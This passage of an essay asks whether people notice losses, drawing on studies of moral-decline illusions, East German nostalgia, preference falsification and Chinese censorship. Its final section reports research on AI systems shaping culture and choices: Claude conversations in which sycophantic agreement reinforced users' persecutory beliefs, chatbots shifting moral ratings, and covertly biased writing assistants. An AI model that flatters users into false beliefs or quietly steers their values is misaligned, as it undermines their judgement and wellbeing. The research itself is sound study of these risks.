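The small moral changes that people reported for the years before their birth were not statistically significant in either study. People of all ages seem to think that morals began to decline around the time they were born. They can't all be right if they mean the same thing by morals, because a 65-year-old and a 25-year-old would date the start of the same decline forty years apart. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern does not prove that the two biases they propose cause the illusion.

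It is less certain that behaviour stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a critical blog essay, points out that most of the questions about the present cover only about 2000 to 2015. The one series that goes back to the 1960s is about whether people are afraid to walk alone near home at night. About a third said yes both then and now, although the rate of violent crime is now roughly two and a half times as high. The answers stayed the same because many people had moved to safer suburbs in the meantime.

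The essay's author also suspected that the statistic was hiding large changes. The share of Americans who think most people can be trusted has fallen from about 45% to 30% over some fifty years, yet the year of the survey explains only 0.8% of the variation in answers. A short calculation supports the suspicion. If trust falls steadily by 15 percentage points and researchers survey equal numbers each year, the share of variation that the year explains is

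(0.15² / 12) / (0.375 × 0.625) = 0.0019 / 0.234, or about 0.8%.

The top line measures how much the yearly averages vary, and the bottom line measures how much individual answers vary. The result is tiny because people disagree so much within any one year. By the same calculation, answers to a question that splits people evenly could shift by about nine points while the year explained only 0.3% of the variation in answers. So the surveys rule out a collapse in everyday decency over the years they cover, but not a moderate decline or improvement.

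Even if trust has fallen, people's general sense of decline is a poor way to detect it. People reported decline about as often in the 1950s as in the 2010s, as we would expect if they complained equally often whether or not anything had been lost. A real decline would match these constant reports only if it had continued at the same pace throughout.

Astral Codex Ten offers another explanation, in which people are right that morals have declined by the standards they grew up with. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that being moral meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50% of Americans and premarital sex had become normal, so by her standards morals had declined. This could explain why each generation dates the decline from about its own birth. If so, she has noticed a real change, and her grandchildren might disagree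 only about whether what was lost was worth keeping. But the explanation fits the general surveys better than the studies that asked only about kindness and honesty, which people of most generations value.

The participants did think some things had improved. In the surveys, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same about people with disabilities and gay people. They seem to have judged more accurately when the question named a group and a kind of treatment.

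People may make the opposite mistake about periods beyond living memory. *The Improvement Default* proposes that people who lack information about a period assume that things got better. The researchers tested this by asking about subjects such as the happiness of Romans between 210 and 410 AD, and mentioned the sacking of Rome in only half of the questions. Someone who makes this assumption could still imagine a decline in her own lifetime while overlooking a real one that her great-grandparents suffered.

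### East Germany after the Wall

Germans call nostalgia for East Germany *Ostalgie*, from *Ost* (east). In 1990 many eastern shoppers dropped their old brands for western ones. Within a few years some were buying the eastern brands again, and the anthropologist Daphne Berdahl described how these ordinary goods had come to represent a way of life that was gone. The shoppers had not particularly wanted the eastern coffee when it was the only kind sold, so their later nostalgia may have had more to do with what had happened to them since.

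In a 2009 poll for the federal government, Emnid asked eastern Germans about East Germany. Forty-nine per cent agreed that it had more good sides than bad and that life there had been good, despite some problems. Another 8% thought that it had mostly good sides and that life there had been happier and better than in reunified Germany. Newspapers could fairly report that 57% defended East Germany.

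The 57% of eastern Germans who saw more good than bad in the old state did not necessarily want it back. In the same year, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 85% of eastern Germans approved of the change to a multiparty system and 82% approved of the change to a market economy. These were separate polls, but if both are roughly right, at least 42% of eastern Germans saw more good than bad in the old state and also approved of the end of one-party rule.

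Many East Germans missed having a secure job, and they had in fact lost that security. The East German state guaranteed work and kept many factories overstaffed to provide it. After 1989, employment in the East fell by about a third within a few years, and in 2005 nearly one in five eastern workers was unemployed. The guarantee was also an obligation, since the state could prosecute people who refused to work. A former welder who says "nobody worried about being laid off" is describing something he valued and lost. If he says that people were kinder then, he could be right, since neighbours who can't buy a spare part have good reason to help one another. But people also say this about the past in countries that never had a wall or such shortages, so his saying it is weak evidence that kindness declined.

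Some of the 57% may have been missing their youth, like the old man in Orwell's pub. Others may have defended the old state because they were tired of western Germans telling them that their lives had been wasted. Pollsters could partly separate these motives by asking western Germans of the same age about the 1980s, since they had grown older too but had kept their institutions. (Growing up in East Germany may also have changed what people expect from a government, and so the standard they judge by.)

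Young people's views are harder to use as evidence. Klaus Schroeder, a political scientist who surveyed school pupils in the 2000s, reported that fewer than half of those in eastern Germany called East Germany a dictatorship. They were too young to remember it, so their answers show what parents and teachers had told them or left out. A parent who describes every summer camp but never mentions the border may leave a child with a pleasant picture of the country without saying anything false.

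### Managing nostalgia from above

Governments have tried to stop people from missing the past. In the 1960s, the Chinese Communist Party organised meetings at which older peasants and workers described their misery before the revolution of 1949, so that younger people would appreciate how well they lived. Organisers sometimes served chaff and wild plants to illustrate this hardship. Guo Wu traces the practice in *Recalling Bitterness* (2014). People who attended remember old peasants who, when asked to describe the worst hunger of their lives, began to talk about the famine of 1959 to 1961, which the Party's own policies had caused.

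It might be easier to prevent the memories from coming back. Howard cites the psychologist Dorthe Berntsen's finding that specific things in people's surroundings are the most common triggers of involuntary memories. A government that renames streets, demolishes a church and takes the old songs off the radio removes many of these triggers without having to argue with anyone. People might still remember the church if asked about it, but they would have fewer reminders of it.

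In Scotland, nostalgia survived, but people became nostalgic for something new. After the Jacobite rising of 1745, the British government banned Highland dress for most men and boys, and lifted the ban only in 1782. When George IV visited Edinburgh in 1822, Sir Walter Scott arranged the festivities and asked gentlemen to come in tartan. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper argued that most of the patterns people now associate with particular clans date from about this time or later. Highlanders had lost a good deal by then, including much of the power of the clans and, in many places, their land. But a visitor could not have learned what they had lost by studying the costumes, because their great-grandparents had never worn those patterns.

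Software can influence which parts of their past people revisit. *The Future of Nostalgia* (2025), a philosophical essay that shares its title with Boym's book, argues that predictive algorithms bring back whatever was most popular and leave out things that people have forgotten but might have reason to remember. A platform that resurfaces a user's most-liked photographs might show her a wedding every June but never the friend she used to walk home with. She could often feel nostalgic without being reminded of the friend. The essay does not measure how often this happens.

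*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI system can change people's opinion of the past. In the experiment, 240 people in Britain and the United States each talked to either a language model trained only on text published before 1930 or a current model. They also tried to predict how their model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her.

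Before the session, participants thought people a hundred years ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Among those who used the older model, the gap was 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and it disappeared by the end of the session, which typically lasted 22 minutes. In the other group, the gap narrowed from 0.61 to 0.54. Ratings of people today hardly changed, but those who used the older model lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66. They also lowered their rating of people twenty years ago, a time many of them could remember, from 5.62 to 5.24, though the other group's rating fell about half as much.

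Yakura and colleagues regard this as the correction of an illusion. It may be, but old opinions about married women's jobs are weak evidence of whether neighbours were honest with each other. The researchers measured the change straight afterwards, so it may not have lasted. No controlling system was involved, and the participants knew what kind of model they were using. Still, a short conversation lowered people's opinion of the past, and the same method might do so even when the past deserved its good reputation.

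### When to take it seriously

Nostalgia is most useful to an investigator when it is specific. If someone says "The factory had a clinic, and it treated our children free," she can look for the building, a staff list and perhaps a former nurse, but she has nothing to look up if they only say "People used to care about each other." The people she relies on should also have been there at the time. A granddaughter may be sincerely fond of the clinic, but if her fondness comes from her grandmother's account, it adds no further evidence.

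Agreement among many people is weaker evidence when they have all drawn on the same source. If a hundred former workers all watched a television series about life in the East, they may agree partly because of the series. The account of a colleague who emigrated to Canada in 1990 and never saw it would be better evidence than ten more from people who had, particularly if he disliked the factory but still remembers the clinic.

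Records can confirm that the clinic existed, was free and closed in 1991, but not that the workers would be better off with all of their old lives back. Most of the people who miss the clinic are not asking for that.

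## What did people notice under governments that tried to shape them?

In May 1989 the East German government announced that nearly 99% of voters had approved its candidates in the local elections. Six months later the Berlin Wall fell, and in a free election the following March the renamed ruling party won about 16%. Officials had doctored the May result, but volunteers who watched the counting still saw large majorities in favour. Voting yes meant folding the ballot paper and dropping it into the box. Anyone who wanted to cross out a name in private had to walk to the booth in front of the officials.

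Either most of those voters had wanted the government in May and changed their minds by March, or many of them had not wanted it in May and had hidden that. The same two explanations are possible for any population that looks content under a controlling system. People who no longer want what they lost have probably not noticed the loss, but people who still want it and are hiding it (preference falsification) have noticed, and they may speak up as soon as it is safe.

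### How a majority stays hidden

Just before the revolutions of 1989, the economist Timur Kuran published a theory of the second kind in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). He wanted to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. A CIA study in September 1977 found that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, and 16 months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the revolution from exile, was still telling close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion.

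In Kuran's model, everyone has a private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, and a public one. What they say in public depends on reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters, and a larger side can reward them more. Integrity matters because people dislike saying what they don't believe. Kuran leaves out any hope of changing the government, since one more person speaking up has almost no effect on whether it changes.

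Suppose a person's private preference, x, runs from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition). If reputation and integrity both vary in straight lines, which is simpler than Kuran's own version, a person joins the opposition in public once the share of people who have already joined reaches

threshold = ½ − k(x − ½)

Here k is the weight of integrity relative to reputation. If k is 0.8, the government's strongest opponent joins the opposition once 10% of people have, someone indifferent joins at 50%, and the most loyal supporter joins at 90%. If both sides double their rewards, k falls to 0.4, and the thresholds for the strongest opponent and the most loyal supporter become 30% and 70%. So heavier pressure keeps opponents quiet for longer, but it also makes supporters desert the government sooner once most people have turned against it.

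Small differences in how many others people need to see protesting before they join can have large effects. In an invented town of 100 people, 90 dislike the government. Five of them will protest whatever anyone else does. The sixth and seventh will each join if they see six others protesting. The eighth needs to see seven, the ninth eight, and so on up to the ninetieth, who needs to see 89. On Monday the five protest and nobody joins them. On Tuesday the police insult the sixth person's son, and she decides that five is enough. She makes six, so the seventh joins, then the eighth, and by evening all 90 are in the square, although the number of people who dislike the government hasn't changed since Monday.

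On Monday, each of the 90 knew their own opinion but not the opinions of the other 89. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* tested the theory with computer simulations and found that, with some refinements, it does produce rare but sweeping cascades. The results depended crucially on how much people knew about what everyone else was doing. A government may therefore protect itself better by keeping photographs of a small protest out of the newspapers than by arguing with the protesters.

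Events in 1989 fitted the theory well, and Kuran soon wrote about them. A few thousand people marched in Leipzig in late September, about 70,000 on 9 October, when the security forces held back, and around 300,000 two weeks later. When pollsters later asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution, 76% said that it had taken them completely by surprise. Many of these people must have known that they were unhappy, but they had not known how many others were or what those others would do.

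People would also have been surprised if opinions had really changed within a year or two. Confidential surveys found that young East Germans' attachment to socialism fell steeply in the late 1980s, so some of the marchers had probably changed their minds recently, not just lost their fear.

Kuran's model also suggests that what people say after a revolution may be unreliable. Once 90% of a country has joined the opposition, even those who loved the old government have a motive to join and claim they never liked it. Some of them may come to believe that claim, given how people reconstruct their old opinions.

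### Talk that the powerful don't hear

People who hide what they want from the government may still tell one another. The political scientist James Scott collected examples of such talk in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He called what subordinates and rulers say in front of each other the public transcript, and what subordinates say among themselves the hidden transcript. One example comes from the memoirs of Mary Livermore, a white governess on a plantation in the American South. The enslaved cook, Aggy, was normally quiet and deferential. Her master accused her daughter of a petty theft and beat her while Aggy looked on. After he left the kitchen, Aggy turned to Livermore and predicted, at length and with relish, a day of bloody revenge on white people. The master would have called Aggy contented, with some reason, given what she said in front of him.

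Scott had found something similar in the Malaysian village where he lived in the late 1970s. Richer farmers had begun to hire combine harvesters, which took away much of the paid work that poorer neighbours relied on. The poor stayed polite to the rich in public, but in private they called them stingy and recalled the gifts and feasts that the rich used to provide. They knew what had changed and had a standard for judging it, but they weren't free to complain to people whose help they might soon need.

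Scott concluded that outsiders greatly overestimate how far subordinate people accept their position, but he allowed for two exceptions. Subordinates may believe in the system if many of them can expect to hold power one day, as young men can where elders rule. They may also be persuaded if someone isolates them from one another and watches them closely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps. The religious settlement that forbids letters to relatives who have left could meet both conditions if its members report on each other and hope to become elders.

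Hidden talk is not always sincere. A villager who liked his landlord might not say so when his neighbours were grumbling, so someone who relied only on hidden talk could overestimate resentment. Scott's method is also unlikely to find a want that people have lost, because people don't complain about something they have stopped missing.

### East and West Germans after 1990

After a regime ends, researchers can test the first explanation, that it changed what people want. If East Germans had merely been repeating the official line, their answers should have become much like West Germans' once it was safe to speak. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large household survey to test this. Interviewers had asked people in both parts of Germany in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people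 who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say the state should do so alone or mostly.

We can attribute this gap to the regime only if there is evidence that the two populations would otherwise have been alike. Germans' views on unemployment benefits did not affect the 1945 border, which depended on where the armies stood and what the Allies agreed. Before the war, average incomes were almost identical on both sides of what became the border. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for people's income, work, education and family, and for how much they were likely to receive from the state. Payments from richer regions to poorer ones explained about a quarter of the gap, but the rest remained.

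Comparing age groups provides better evidence. Among people born after 1975, who were children or young teenagers when the Wall fell, easterners were only 3 to 11 points more likely than westerners to favour the state. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points, depending on the question. In the West, older people tended to want less from the state than younger people did, so age alone does not explain why older easterners wanted more.

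The argument is least convincing on emigration. About three million people left for the West before the government built the Wall in 1961. If they were the ones who most disliked state control, those who stayed would favour it more even if the regime had never changed anyone's mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that a difference caused by emigration should have lasted, but the gap shrank between 1997 and 2002, and about two thirds of that change came from individuals changing their answers. Emigration therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still account for part of the gap. Other economists have since found that the two halves of Germany already differed before the division.

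If the trend from 1997 to 2002 had continued, the gap between easterners and westerners would have closed about 20 to 40 years after reunification. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, the gap remained, and individual easterners had barely moved closer to westerners since 2002. Even among people born in the 1990s, those whose parents had lived in the East were clearly more likely to favour the state on two of the five questions than those with western parents. Families can pass on attitudes that a regime taught them, as well as memories it would like to erase.

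Both explanations therefore apply to East Germany. Many people had hidden their dislike of one-party rule, and by 1997 many sincerely agreed with the old state about who should look after the unemployed. But this agreement does not show that they had failed to notice a loss. They had lived with a state that guaranteed work, and some may have liked that part of it. West Germany had shaped its citizens too, and they had never lived with guaranteed work. The comparison shows that people's wants depend on the system they live under, without showing which group was the better judge.

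### A new set of textbooks

In Germany everything changed at once, from the newspapers to the price of bread, so nobody can say which part of the old system changed people's views. A study of Chinese schools isolates the effect of textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced new high school textbooks in different provinces in different years, with the explicit aim of influencing what young people believe. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used these differences in timing to measure the textbooks' effect, based on a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University.

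The method compares changes in trust between provinces. Suppose, with invented figures, that a province switched to the new textbooks in 2006, and that 50% of its students who started high school in 2005 trust government officials, compared with 57% of those who started a year later. In a province that did not switch that year, the figure rises from 50% to 52%. Two points of the increase would have happened anyway, and the other five are the effect of the new textbooks. All of these students were at the same university and under the same government when they answered, so fear of that government is unlikely to explain the difference, unless the new textbooks also made students more afraid.

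The new curriculum often worked as intended. Cantoni and colleagues found that students who had used it had a higher opinion of how China was governed, trusted officials more, were more sceptical of free markets and held different views about democracy. The evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. The students had also studied the material for the university entrance exam and done well enough to get into Peking University, so some of the effect may come from students repeating answers they had learned rather than saying what they believed.

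A student could hardly have noticed this influence by examining her own opinions. She had no earlier opinion of the bond market to compare with her present one, and all her classmates had read the same chapter. Comparing that chapter with an older brother's textbook at home would have helped, if she had thought to do it.

### Free internet for students in Beijing

Governments can use schools to change what people think and censorship to limit the information they get. In *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens when censorship is lifted. They wanted to know whether people lack uncensored news because they can't get it, as in Orwell, or because they don't want it, as in Huxley.

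In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already used software to get round the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites. They offered about two thirds of the others, chosen at random, 18 months' free use of a premium tool of this kind, worth $25 a month. They also spent four months encouraging about two thirds of this group, again chosen at random, to read foreign news. For the first two months they sent these students newsletters describing the blocked sites and explaining that the sites often reported sensitive events differently. Over the next two they sent four short quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

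Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students given just the tool ever activated it, while 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Students who used the tool spent time on Google, YouTube and Facebook but almost no time on foreign news sites, and this did not change over the 18 months.

The newsletters didn't change how much news students read either, but the quizzes led them to read more. During those two months, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, compared with only 12.9 minutes for paying subscribers in America. More importantly, the students kept reading for a year after the last quiz. They read more in weeks when the site carried more news that Chinese outlets had left out, and they began to spend more time on Wikipedia. When the free subscription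 ran out, about 23% of them paid to renew it.

By the end, these students also knew and believed different things:

- They were 42% more likely to have heard of recent protests in Greater China, such as those in Hong Kong in 2014. Hardly anyone claimed to know of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up.
- Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.
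- They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, almost a percentage point less than the other students did.
- They were 13.5 points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, compared with 21% of the others. They were no more likely to report having joined protests.

The researchers also sent the same encouragement to some students without giving them the tool, and those students' views did not change. So the students who read foreign news were probably not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

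Fear does not explain the lack of interest very well. A payment of $2.50 would hardly reassure anyone who was afraid of the police, and most of the students who used the tool also visited pornographic sites with it, knowing that it logged their activity. Chen and Yang also checked for preference falsification, which is when people misreport their real views. They gave half of the students four harmless statements and asked only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same four plus "I completely trust the central government of China." If the second group's average is 0.3 higher, about 30% agree with the extra statement, and no student has to reveal their own answer. By this method, 69.7% did not completely trust the government, compared with 68.9% when the researchers asked directly. The students were evidently willing to admit this, though it is a mild admission and the researchers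 had promised them anonymity.

More than 99% of the students already knew that the government censors the internet, but they thought little of what it blocked was worth reading. Chen and Yang think reading it changed the students' minds, though they can't rule out that the quizzes simply started a habit. In either case, the newsletter results suggest that telling people they are missing something does little good; the students had to use the uncensored internet for a while before they wanted it.

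Most of these students also did not remember losing the news site. The *New York Times* started its Chinese edition in 2012, and the government blocked it within months, when many of them were still at school. They are more like the grandchildren of the banned choir's singers than the singers themselves. It is encouraging that a few quizzes could interest them in the site, though the citizens of Huxley's World State would have needed more than quizzes.

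What they learned did not spread far. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. The researchers estimated that giving every student free access would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers, a leak about hidden wealth, by only 3 percentage points. They estimated that free access combined with encouragement would raise the share to 98%, assuming the government did not intervene.

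Some of the students' new opinions were no more accurate than their old ones. Those who had read foreign news became slightly too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market and far too optimistic about American growth. Foreign newspapers let readers check a government's account independently, but their editors also make mistakes.

### The day Instagram stopped working

The Beijing students had grown up behind the firewall, but millions of people in China were using Instagram every day when the government blocked it in late September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts report in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that many users got a VPN, a tool like the one the Beijing students received, so that they could keep posting photographs. Two days after the block, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They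 Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

A VPN that gives access to Instagram also gives access to Twitter, Facebook and everything else the firewall blocks. Hobbs and Roberts found that after the government blocked Instagram, more people in China began to use these long-blocked sites, and some who had shown no interest in politics started to discuss the protests and talk to activists. The Instagram block had led people to news that the government had kept from them for years without much complaint.

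This seems to conflict with the Beijing experiment, in which access alone led to almost no political reading. But the Instagram users had gone to some trouble to get a VPN, while the students were given one. A large protest in Hong Kong also gave people something to look for. And even if only a few percent of those who evaded the block took an interest in politics, that would still be a lot of people in a country the size of China.

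Chinese censors more often use obstacles that people hardly notice, such as slowing down a foreign site or deleting a single post. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for getting around censorship, points out that the information is still there, but a little inconvenience keeps most people from reaching it. A user whose foreign search engine takes ten seconds to load may blame her phone and switch to a Chinese search engine. After a month the new search engine is a habit, and she can't point to a particular day when she lost anything.

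An abrupt ban also lets people see that others have lost the same thing. Everyone who opened Instagram that morning had the same problem, and by the next day they were swapping instructions online. In terms of Kuran's model, each person could see how many others minded. If the app had got slower by a second a month, people would have given up on it at different times and for what looked like different reasons.

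It is plausible that people notice abrupt losses and miss slow ones, but these studies don't prove it, because none compared a sudden block with a gradual one of the same site. Instagram's users also differed from the Beijing students because they already knew what they liked about the service. Timing matters too, since a crisis can lead people to evade the firewall even without a new ban on a favourite app. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found a similar rise in evasion during the pandemic. To separate the effect of speed from these other factors, a researcher would have to slow a popular service gradually in some cities, cut it off overnight in others, and then ask users in both what had changed.

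There are exceptions, since people sometimes notice gradual changes and accept sudden ones. The Malaysian villagers Scott studied knew well how the manners of the rich had changed over several harvests, perhaps because they met these neighbours every day and had lost wages. San Franciscans became more supportive of a ban on plastic water bottles within days of it taking effect. People probably notice a loss more easily when it is sudden, but they may still decide that they don't mind it.

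### What these governments left alone

None of these governments controlled everything that might have revealed a loss. Enslaved people on American plantations could talk among themselves at night. Most East Germans could watch West German television. Beijing students could buy software to get round the firewall for less than $25 a month, though only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly did. People had parents and grandparents who remembered earlier times, and the state could not monitor every conversation at home.

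These openings sometimes helped the government. Chen and Yang mention a study by Kern and Hainmueller, who found that western television made East Germans more supportive of their own regime. The viewers may have watched it mainly for entertainment. Emigration also has mixed effects. More than 600,000 people moved from East to West Germany between the building of the Wall and the end of 1988, and people who leave can describe without fear what their country has lost. But those who notice the most may also be the most likely to leave, which would make the remaining population look more content.

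A government that closed all these openings could presumably hide more, but it would also be harder to study. Even in Beijing, political pressure made Chen and Yang stop recruiting early at one of their two universities. Researchers who want to know what North Koreans have noticed mostly have to ask escapees, who are not a typical sample.

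## What do people notice when software and AI systems shape their choices?

The officials who rewrote China's textbooks meant to change what students believed. A company that sells a writing assistant may only want people to keep using it, but a product that millions use every day can change what they want even if nobody planned it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could shape a whole culture, including its beliefs, practices and values as well as its art. An idea or custom survives only if people adopt it and pass it on. Many that survive, such as recipes and currencies, help the people who use them. Harmful ones spread too, but those that ruin a community usually disappear with it. For example, a sect that forbids its members to have children must keep finding converts or die out. Nobody designed this limit and it often fails, but it has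 kept culture roughly in line with human interests.

Printing and television changed how ideas spread, but people still had to write the ideas down, choose between them and repeat them. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could gradually take over all of this work. Ideas might then spread because AI systems can easily produce them and pass them on, and the childless sect's message could keep circulating after its last member had died. An idea's survival would depend less on whether it was good for people. This argument is about a possible future and does not rest on measurements of any actual culture.

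Kulveit and colleagues say people would "not necessarily" notice and stop it, mainly because companies that profit from replacing people with AI would also use their money to influence politics and public opinion. On this account, people could see what was happening and still fail to prevent it.

### A loss that hides itself

In the workshop paper *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) makes the stronger claim that if AI systems slowly change people's cultural preferences, people will find nothing wrong. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but they judge their culture by preferences that the same culture gave them. If those preferences change, they will judge the changed culture by the new ones and think they simply want different things now. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, elections and public consultations cannot protect a culture, because they work only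 if people mind what is happening. The paper therefore calls for rules to be in place beforehand, along with an index of human influence over culture.

This resembles the World State in Huxley's *Brave New World*, but with no one like Mustapha Mond, who remembers what the society gave up. Sahoo says in one place that people cannot recognise a cultural loss of this kind and in another that they "may never" feel it. The second, weaker claim is plausible, since people do forget their old opinions and take the world they grew up in as normal.

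The first version is partly true by definition. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI displaces people from making and passing on culture and people can no longer recognise this. A population that noticed would therefore not count as captured. The contrast with economic loss is also too sharp. The malnourished women whom Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh lacked clean water, a material deprivation, but had apparently felt no anger about it.

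A loss would go completely unnoticed only if everything people judge by changed together. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that technology helps form what people want, but they divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to broad values such as security. These layers can conflict. A man who watches short videos until two in the morning wants the next video, but he also wants to be awake when his children have breakfast. If the app has changed only his momentary wants, he can still use his other preferences to criticise it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly accept in a footnote that culture shapes preferences, but say we can still study how a culture affects human welfare.

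Research on people who use AI and social media can test parts of Sahoo's claim. If the flat version were right, people influenced by a system would not object when they learned how it influenced them, regret what they did under its influence, or wish it did not exist.

### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the team had other Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

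They looked for three ways in which an assistant might lead people away from their own judgement, and illustrated them with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant could distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her into thinking that economic needs override the environment. Or it could distort her action if she asked it to write her comment to the council and then sent something that does not express her view.

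Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality was rare, appearing in about 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. They usually arose because Claude enthusiastically agreed with something the user already believed, in some cases that colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer still, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

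These rates measure the potential for loss of judgement, not actual loss. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient who relies on her for prescriptions and explanations. The doctor could misuse that power, but most patients come to no harm. A user who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative and gets a firm yes may ignore the answer, or may already have decided to leave him. The classifications are also rough, with more than 95% of the model's ratings falling within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so a person might have given a moderate rating to a case the model rated severe.

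The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed it. In about 270 conversations (0.018%), users had done something that did not fit their values, typically sending a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted. Many of these users regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

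These people still had a sense of how they would normally write to someone they loved, and they could see that the message didn't fit it. The recipient's reaction may have helped them notice, since some got an angry reply or found that their partner had blocked them. A user who believes his neighbours are spying on him gets no such correction, because he can take a friendly wave as part of the plot.

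These cases don't show that people usually notice when an assistant has acted for them. The researchers used regret as one of the signs for finding cases, so it would naturally be common among them. They would have missed someone who sent the same kind of message, was happy with how things turned out and never thought about it again, as well as someone who regretted the message but told only her sister.

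The researchers found no one in this sample whose values had clearly been distorted. Sahoo's claim predicts this, because someone whose values had changed would have nothing to complain about. But the researchers would also have found no one if Claude had changed no one's values, so the result doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

Users' ratings are also little help in detecting these distortions. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values, again partly because regret helped to identify those cases. A company that trained its assistant to win immediate approval could therefore encourage the conversations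 that worry Sharma and colleagues. But the users may have had good reason to be pleased. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter and gets a complete draft has got what she asked for, and only she can say whether it expresses what she meant.

### Five minutes on whether nepotism is wrong

Experiments can show more directly whether a chatbot changes what people value. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler.

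After rating each act, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5, and it picked a direction at random if the rating was exactly 5. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later. The table shows the average ratings.

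| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot moved people about half a point towards leniency and a point and a quarter towards strictness, and the shifts lasted at least two weeks. The change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction, although Teng and colleagues say the effect grew.

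The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway, as some of the ratings of spanking probably did. The harmless chats can't rule out drift as the explanation, because their average combines high and low first ratings, which could drift in opposite directions and cancel out. The researchers report that a further analysis did rule it out. Even so, the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the chatbot's arguments and how much from spending five minutes thinking about the act.

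The paper says that the participants were unaware of any attempt to influence them, but its only evidence is that they found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. People can like someone who is obviously arguing with them, and a student who had just heard several reasons to go easier on the manager presumably knew that the chatbot disagreed with her. She might not have known that her own rating had changed, just as most of the students who read about spanking didn't know theirs had. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask her to recall her first rating.

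Saying that these people had lost a moral value would also exaggerate the change. Someone who moves from 7.5 to 7 still thinks nepotism is seriously wrong, and the participants' views about how much punishment people deserved changed little and inconsistently. The result matters more if people have such conversations every day with a system that always leans the same way, a situation that a five-minute experiment can't reproduce.

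### Suggestions that seem balanced

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them, while they think they are stating their own views. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant secretly biased towards one side were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

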